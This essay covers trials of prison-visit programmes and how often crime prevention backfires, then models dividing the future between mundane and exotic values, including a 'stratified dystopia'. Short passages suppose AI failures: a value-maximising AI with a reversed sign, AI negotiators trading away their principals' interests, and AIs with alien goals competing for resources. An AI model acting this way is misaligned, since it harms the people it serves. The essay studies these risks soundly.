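Prison visits for young offenders have had one of the clearest tests of any attempt to do good. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began meeting delinquent teenagers to scare them out of committing more crimes. Their descriptions of prison included exaggerated stories of rape and murder. In 1979 a television documentary about the programme, "Scared Straight", reported that 16 of the 17 teenagers it followed had stayed out of trouble for three months. More than 30 places across the United States copied the programme.

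The film had no comparison group. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, collected nine trials that did. Together the trials involved 946 young people, whom researchers divided between prison visits and no visit, nearly always at random. Seven of the trials recorded how many in each group got into trouble again, and the review gives percentages for six of them:

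| Trial | Offended after a visit (%) | Offended without a visit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43 | 17 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17 | 12 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41 | 39 |
| Texas, 1981 | 36–39 | 28 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41 | 11 |
| California, 1983 | 81 | 67 |

The trials counted different things, such as arrests or new court cases, so the rows can't be compared. But the visitors did worse in every row, and slightly worse in the seventh trial. Combining all seven, Petrosino and colleagues found that a visit multiplied the odds of offending by about 1.7. If 30% of a group would have offended anyway, a visit raises that to about 42%.

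The New Jersey trial shows how the film could mislead. Among the teenagers who never went to the prison, 89% committed no new offence in the next six months, so the film's success rate of 94% over three months was close to what one might expect from doing nothing. In trials in Kansas and Mississippi, the visitors' behaviour improved as the months passed, but so did that of the teenagers who did not visit. Comparing the visitors only with their own past would have made both programmes look successful.

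The trials have weaknesses. In New Jersey, three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers didn't assign them as the researchers had asked. One of the two Michigan trials left out an unknown number of people who failed to turn up. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, another version of the same review, reports that dropping the New Jersey trial lowers the multiplier to about 1.5, dropping that Michigan trial raises it to about 2.0, and dropping both leaves it at 1.7. In each case the increase in offending is larger than chance would easily explain. In Texas, however, the teenagers' own reports suggested that the visitors had behaved slightly better, while official records showed the opposite. All the trials are American, and the latest dates from 1992.

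Nobody involved seems to have wanted more crime, so Ngo's fear of success explains little here. The organisers had a plausible theory, and it was hard for them to see that it was wrong. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers who answered a survey all supported the programme, and the prisoners were enthusiastic. In California, the visitors' attitudes improved on all eight measures, but more of them were arrested than in the other group. The visits also cost little, at less than a dollar per teenager in one Maryland programme, and they appealed to people who wanted to get tough on crime.

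Prison tours kept those advantages even after the evidence against them was published. In 2003, a year after the first edition of the review, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up tours for pupils at risk of offending. A later television series, "Beyond Scared Straight", became the most popular programme in its channel's history.

### How often do programmes do harm?

Prison visits may be a rare exception. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, went through 15 systematic reviews of programmes meant to prevent crime, from mentoring to military-style boot camps. The reviews covered 574 studies with 645 separate results, each comparing people in a programme with people outside it. Welsh and Rocque counted a result as harmful if the people in the programme did worse by a statistically significant margin. Here are the totals, with some of the individual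 types:

| Programme | Less crime | No clear effect | More crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison visits ("Scared Straight") | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Boot camps | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 27 | 24 | 4 |
| Drug courts | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Anti-bullying programmes | 34 | 47 | 1 |
| Mentoring | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| All 15 types | 232 | 391 | 22 |

Harmful results made up 3.4% of the total, and about one study in 26 had one. Results showing no clear effect were almost eighteen times as common. In this field, Hirschman's futility thesis would therefore have been right much more often than his perversity thesis, but both would often have been wrong, since 36% of the results showed less crime.

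Some of the 22 harmful results are probably due to chance. By the usual standard of significance, a programme that does nothing will appear harmful about 2.5% of the time. If 400 of the results came from such programmes, about ten would appear harmful by chance. Welsh and Rocque say they can't rule out chance where only a few studies of one type had bad results, as with drug courts. They also note that ten of the 22 studies found no harm, or some benefit, on other outcomes.

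The count can also miss harmful programmes. Five of the seven prison-visit results appear in the table as having no clear effect, because each trial was too small to settle the matter alone. Only the combined figures showed that visits probably increase crime. Other harmful programmes may be listed as having no clear effect for the same reason. Researchers are also less likely to publish unfavourable results. About two-thirds of the studies that found harm were unpublished reports or dissertations, which reviewers found only because they searched for them.

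The best-known explanation for such harm comes from the criminologist Joan McCord, who thought that young offenders learn from each other when a programme brings them together. A teenager who has stolen once meets others who steal every week, and finds that they admire him for stealing. All four harmful programmes for juveniles in Welsh and Rocque's sample worked with groups. But so do many successful ones, and five of the harmful programmes for adults worked with people one at a time. Welsh and Rocque think there may be other causes, such as the stigma of being marked as an offender.

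We can't use these figures to estimate how often whole movements backfire. Researchers can't randomly assign environmental movements to countries, and a movement makes more enemies than a mentoring scheme does. We can't get a rate from Ngo's examples either, because he chose them for having, he thought, gone wrong. But only about one in thirty of the crime-prevention results went in the opposite direction to the aim, so anyone who predicts that a new effort will do the same needs a specific reason to expect it.

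## Could a future divided among values be bad for every one of them?

We can't run trials on the long-term future, as researchers could with prison visits for a few hundred teenagers, so we have to judge how it might turn out from models and guesses about what people will want. Some models suggest that groups with very different values could divide up the universe and each get nearly everything they want. We can also use these models to ask whether a division could be bad for every group at once.

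### Near and distant resources

Nardo (2025), in *Stratified Utopia*, sorts human values into two rough groups. Mundane values concern things like weekend parties, the admiration of friends and raising children. People can satisfy them with modest resources, near Earth and fairly soon. Under exotic values, such as the wish to maximise total wellbeing, twice the resources are always worth twice as much, wherever and whenever they are, and a mind running on a computer counts as much as one in a body. Nardo thinks most people hold both kinds.

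The evidence for this split is mostly introspection. Nardo imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger and finds that this would not change the wish for a good weekend. Nardo admits that this test may be unreliable, since people think about the universe in the abstract and about parties in detail.

If the split is real, the two kinds of values hardly compete. In a stratified utopia, people use the region around Earth for mundane values and the distant galaxies for exotic ones. The innermost layer is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries, and beyond them are virtual worlds and minds unlike ours. In the outermost layer, machines have arranged matter to satisfy exotic values as fully as possible, and there may be nobody who can feel anything.

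Forethought describes a similar compromise, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. In *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the same series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. By giving up the Milky Way, the utilitarians would therefore lose one part in 20 billion of what they could have had.

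Nardo's argument that this will happen has four premises:

| Premise | Chance | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% | Everyone may die before there is any division |
| Mundane and exotic values dominate, with comparable influence | 50% | One value may win outright, or AI systems with alien goals may compete for the stars |
| The two kinds of values still favour different resources at that time | 45% | Reflection or competition may lead everyone to care about distant galaxies |
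| The division lasts | 30% | Nobody may be able to enforce old agreements |

Multiplying the four gives about 5%. Nardo calls this multiplication naive and gives a range of 5 to 10% in a reply to a reader.

A short appendix to *Stratified Utopia* describes a stratified dystopia with the same structure. The region around Earth contains the ordinary suffering of people alive today. Further out there is enhanced torture of biological bodies, then simulated hells, and finally matter arranged to produce suffering as efficiently as possible. Nardo treats this as one way the first premise could fail and cites Ngo's survey of pessimisation for how it might happen, but gives no probability.

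An EA Forum summary of the philosopher Toby Ord's work distinguishes dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. Presumably nobody would want a stratified dystopia that was bad by every value, so we need an explanation of how one could come about anyway.

### A model with two regions

Nardo backs up the hopeful case with a small model. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to exotic values, and y the share of distant resources. The totals are:

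mundane total = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic total = x + 100y

So each side cares 100 times as much about its own region as about the other. If they split both regions equally, each gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the mundane side gets everything near Earth and the exotic side gets everything far away, each gets 100. In the worst match, each side gets only the region it hardly cares about and ends up with 1.

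This swapped division is much worse for both sides than an equal split, but no division in the model can be worse than nothing, because neither formula ever goes below zero. A region can help a value or be held by the other side, but nobody can use it to do harm.

The swapped division could leave one side worse off than before and the other slightly better off. Suppose today's Earth is worth 40 to the mundane side and almost nothing to the exotic side, since nearly everything the exotic side could want is in galaxies nobody has reached. The swap would take the mundane side from 40 to 1 and the exotic side from about 0 to 1.

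To represent a stratified dystopia, we have to extend the model beyond Nardo's essay so that someone can use a region against a value. For each region and each value, take the share of resources used for the value and subtract the share used against it. Then:

mundane total = 100 × (net near share) + (net distant share)

exotic total = (net near share) + 100 × (net distant share)

The formula for each value uses the net shares for that value. This assumes that a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, and that harm aimed at one value doesn't affect the other.

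| Near region | Distant region | Mundane total | Exotic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For mundane values | For exotic values | 100 | 100 |
| Half for each | Half for each | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| For exotic values | For mundane values | 1 | 1 |
| Against exotic values | Against mundane values | −1 | −1 |
| Half against each | Half against each | −50.5 | −50.5 |
| Against mundane values | Against exotic values | −100 | −100 |

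The last row is the stratified dystopia. It is possible because the harms are compatible, just as the benefits are. Ruining the near region doesn't use up anything needed to ruin the distant one, so both sides can lose almost everything at once.

If both sides cared equally about the two regions, anyone who wanted to hurt both sides would have to divide the resources between them, and could push both down only to −50.5. The difference grows with more values. Ten values that each depended mainly on a different region could all fall to −100, while ten that depended equally on every region could all fall only to about −11. The exception is a harm that counts heavily against several values at once, as extreme suffering would.

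Neglect alone would not bring a future to −100. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources probably achieve far more than nearly all other uses, and that the worst experiences are far worse than most. In one of their toy models, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average is about 0.03. A future that nobody steers would therefore probably be close to zero by exotic values, and only a search for harm would be likely to find the worst use of a galaxy.

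A smaller loss could still happen by accident. If careless use of the distant region did 1% of the harm that deliberate use could do, the exotic total would be about −1. That is far above −100, but still below zero and below the exotic side's level today.

### Five ways to divide the universe

Nardo considers five ways people might settle who gets what, and argues that they all tend towards the stratified utopia. Some could end in the dystopia much more easily than others.

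In a market, the mundane side would sell its claims on distant galaxies in return for guarantees about Earth. Either side can turn down any offer, so voluntary trade by itself shouldn't leave either worse off. But this protection depends on what each side owns at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that whoever reaches other star systems first might claim them, and anyone left without a share would have nothing to bargain with. A market also lets owners do what they like with their property, including running simulated hells. It would produce a stratified dystopia, though, only if somebody paid for harm on a vast scale, and most buyers would rather have something they enjoy.

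Bargaining gives each side a veto over the whole division. Nardo takes an equal split as the disagreement point and applies two standard solutions, Nash's and Kalai–Smorodinsky's. The latter gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Both solutions select the stratified utopia, where each side gains 49.5. A stratified dystopia could arise only if both sides committed to terrible threats and talks then broke down.

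The model suggests that these two sides would have little reason to threaten each other. In the stratified utopia, the exotic side already has 100 out of a possible 101, so taking all of Earth by extortion would gain it only 1. The mundane side could also gain only 1 by taking the distant galaxies.

By contrast, if two exotic values compete for the same galaxies and each has half the distant region, worth 50, either could gain another 50 by taking the rest. Forethought expects few gains from trade between views that want as many resources as possible at any time, because the best outcome by one view is usually nearly worthless by another. So the danger of threats may come mostly from disputes within a layer, which the model leaves out because it treats all exotic values as one.

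In a war, neither side can refuse to take part. Nardo argues that each would fight hardest for the region it cares about most, and so keep it. A reader commenting on *Stratified Utopia* objects that a real war would more likely end with the winner taking everything, which would give one side 101 and the other 0. War could also leave both regions in ruins, but an empty galaxy is worth 0 in the model. The value could fall below 0 only if somebody kept spending resources on harm after the fighting had been decided, perhaps through machines built to retaliate automatically. Such machines would target what the enemy cares about most, so they would tend to inflict each harm in the region where it hurts most.

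The fourth method is a single powerful AI system that carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Nobody has a veto once the system is running, and one mistake would affect both regions. A reversed sign, like the one in OpenAI's training run, would make the system minimise the sum of the two totals. In Nardo's original model, this leads to the swapped division, where each side gets 1. In the extended model, it leads directly to the stratified dystopia.

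Finally, an autocrat might hold both kinds of values and allocate resources to suit them. An autocrat has no reason to ruin what they care about, but could ruin what others care about, out of cruelty or revenge. The result would be a dystopia for everyone else, but it would be bad by the autocrat's own values only if they made a mistake, such as handing power to a badly designed AI system.

A stratified dystopia thus seems most likely where one decision-maker controls everything and nobody can object. Much of the support for Nardo's first premise is that five quite different methods all lead to the same good outcome. Far fewer of them lead naturally to the bad one.

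### What a right to refuse can do

If every party can refuse a division, none will accept less than it expects to get by refusing. If the fallback is an equal split, neither side in Nardo's model would agree to a division it valued at less than 50.5. This excludes both the stratified dystopia and the swapped division, without requiring goodwill and even if the parties don't understand each other's values.

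The protection can fail in at least four ways.

The first is that refusing may itself become terrible. If both sides have bound themselves to ruin each other's region when talks fail, refusal is worth −100, and either would accept a deal worth −50 if it were the only one on offer. Bargaining theory still predicts that they will agree on 100 each, because both prefer it. The trouble comes when talks fail. With a 5% chance of failure, each side can expect

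0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90

compared with about 97.5 if failure only meant an equal split. If the chance of failure rises above roughly 25%, both would do better to take the equal split and never negotiate. Forethought notes that what would happen without a deal can also change over time.

Delegates can also give away what they were supposed to protect. In Nardo's example, a person with modest values tells an AI system to make as much money as possible, and the system therefore seeks distant galaxies. Suppose the two sides start from an equal split and the mundane side's negotiator is told to acquire as many galaxies as it can. It offers its whole share of the near region for an extra 0.1% of the distant region, which is about 20 million galaxies. Each negotiator has a veto, but neither uses it, because the trade gives the mundane side's negotiator more galaxies and raises the exotic side's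 total from 50.5 to 50.9. The mundane side's total falls to about 0.5.

A veto over trades doesn't cover what others do with their own share. The exotic side might fill its galaxies with something that people near Earth find horrifying, and it would need no trade with them to do so. Those harmed may have no veto at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that digital beings could vastly outnumber biological ones, and that people might own them as they own software today, which would make these beings part of the property under negotiation.

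Lastly, people who agreed to a division may come to regret it. If the mundane side reflected for a thousand years and adopted exotic values, its region would be worth 1 to it instead of 100. That is still better than nothing, but some changes of mind could make the total negative. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on some views about population, a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value. If the exotic side built such a future and then came to hold one of these views, it would judge what it had built to be worse than nothing.

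Nardo also considers dividing the future by time, so that the whole universe goes to mundane values for a million years and to exotic values afterwards. Nardo prefers a division by region, partly because the people alive at the end of the million years would lose Earth under an agreement they had never had the chance to refuse.

How long a mistake lasts depends on the fourth premise. If regions are easier to defend than to conquer, Nardo counts that in favour of persistence, but the same defences would protect a terrible region from outsiders trying to fix it. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) discusses a future of many separate communities and warns of "meta-dystopian enclosure", in which every community is completely closed. If today's conditions continued under such a system, Ramsahoye expects a stable mixture of utopias and dystopias, none of them able to spread. People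 inside a bad community would also be unable to leave, and a right of refusal that belonged to communities or values would not help them.

### Ideals that are terrible by each other's lights

The reader who doubted the war scenario raises a harder problem, in which two people each consider the other's ideal worse than nothing. One may think the natural world is full of suffering, while the other thinks life in an environment run entirely by AI is a kind of torture. Dividing the universe between them would give each person the future they want in one part, but it would also create the future they dread in the other.

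To add this to the model, suppose each side's ideal use of its region reduces the other side's value by h. In the stratified utopia, each side then gets 100 − h. If h is 150, both end up at −50 and would have preferred an empty universe, even though neither made a threat or an error and each used its region exactly as it wished.

Nardo replies that the values people actually hold are seldom like this. Those who think nature is full of suffering usually care about the universe as a whole, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth's forests, which would keep h small for them. Nardo admits to having no good answer for a value that counts the world as bad whenever there is any suffering on Earth, but thinks such values are rare. The reader wasn't persuaded, and expected human values to diverge much more once people had far more power.

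This disagreement is about facts that no one has yet measured. But even where h is large, the parties can bargain over who gets each region and how they use it. If each side accepted a version of its ideal that was worth 80 to itself and reduced the other's total by 10, both would get 70. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues generally for agreements between such opponents, and its first example is deep ecologists and animal welfarists.

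Some deep disagreements are less dangerous than they sound. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who think a great future must be radically different. To the first group, galaxies run by AI successors might seem empty of what matters. The group would then value those galaxies at 0, rather than less than 0, so it would see them as wasted but could still enjoy its own.

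Contested holy places create a different kind of problem, because two mundane values conflict over the same piece of land. Nardo's example is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if the Jewish temple were never rebuilt there, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it. More galaxies wouldn't help, because neither group would accept a copy elsewhere. Both groups could lose the site if they fight over it, but if each has a veto, the site stays as it is, which disappoints one group and leaves neither worse off than before.

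### Can every value go below zero?

A stratified dystopia requires that, for each value, some states are worse than nothing. This is easy to imagine for wellbeing, since suffering is worse than the absence of feeling. It is less clear for other values. Nardo lists imaginary substances that might fill the outer layers, each as rich as possible in one quality, such as truth, beauty, justice or endurance. Lies may be worse than silence, and injustice worse than an empty planet. But a duration can't be negative, so no future could be worse than nothing for someone who valued only endurance.

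If the exotic side had a value of this kind, the bottom row of the table would be −100 and 0. The future would be terrible for one side and worth nothing to the other. The exotic side would have lost an enormous amount compared with what it hoped for, but almost nothing compared with today. A future can therefore be worse than nothing for everyone only if some outcomes are worse than nothing under each side's values.

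### Reasoning back from a picture

The same reader complained that *Stratified Utopia* seemed to start from an attractive future and then look for arguments for it. The layers are very specific, but the account of how anyone would get there is vague. Nardo agreed that the criticism was fair, and that it would be better to start from the most likely future and then ask how desirable it was.

The criticism applies even more to the stratified dystopia. Nardo arrives at it by reversing the utopia and, beyond pointing to Ngo's mechanisms, doesn't say how it would come about. Most of those mechanisms would damage one value at a time. For example, a movement that defeats its own purpose ruins what it cares about but leaves other people's values mostly alone. A complete stratified dystopia would need harm of the right kind in every region.

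Nardo's probabilities don't give us the likelihood of such an outcome either. The 25% chance that the first premise fails also covers extinction and any division that is inefficient without being cruel. We also can't assume that the other three premises would have to hold, because a division can be bad for a value that had no influence over it. The model shows that an outcome near −100 for everyone is consistent with the way the values fit together, but not how likely that outcome is.

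### Good near Earth and bad far away

Fewer things have to go wrong for a mixed outcome than for a complete dystopia. Suppose people use the near region for mundane values while someone uses the distant region against exotic ones. In the extended model, the mundane total is 100 and the exotic total is −100, so the future is bad for the exotic values but not for the mundane ones.

That result may overstate how well the mundane side does. The model gives distant events a weight of only 1 in mundane values because people with modest wants have no use for more galaxies. But someone can be indifferent to a billion extra happy planets and still be appalled by a billion planets of torture. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it plausible that good things have an upper limit while bad things have none, since it seems a dystopia could always be made twice as bad by making it much bigger. If mundane values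 are like this, their compatibility with exotic values is much weaker when things go badly than when things go well. With a weight of 150 on distant suffering, the mundane total would be −50 even though everyone near Earth was thriving.

An example adapted from Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how lopsided the mixed outcomes can be. Suppose again that good and bad things are counted separately, with a limit of 1 on each. A flourishing civilisation around a single star reaches half the limit for good things, and misery on the same scale reaches half the limit for bad things.

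| Around Earth's star | Everywhere else | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Empty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | Good | about 1 | 0 | about 1 |
| Bad | Good | about 1 | −0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Good | Bad | 0.5 | about −1 | about −0.5 |

A good Earth in a terrible universe is worse than nothing. If the rest of the universe is good, a future with a terrible Earth is worth as much as one with a good Earth surrounded by emptiness. Someone who adds up good and bad in proportion to their scale would give almost no weight to what happened around one star.

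People near Earth might never find out what was happening elsewhere. Nardo proposes firewalls to stop information from the outer layers reaching the inner ones, because knowing about the outer layers could make ordinary life seem trivial, and messages from them might change people's values. This protection is useful if the outer layers are good, but if those layers are bad, the firewalls would hide that from the people most likely to object. Those people would have agreed to the division and received everything it promised them, and they would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.
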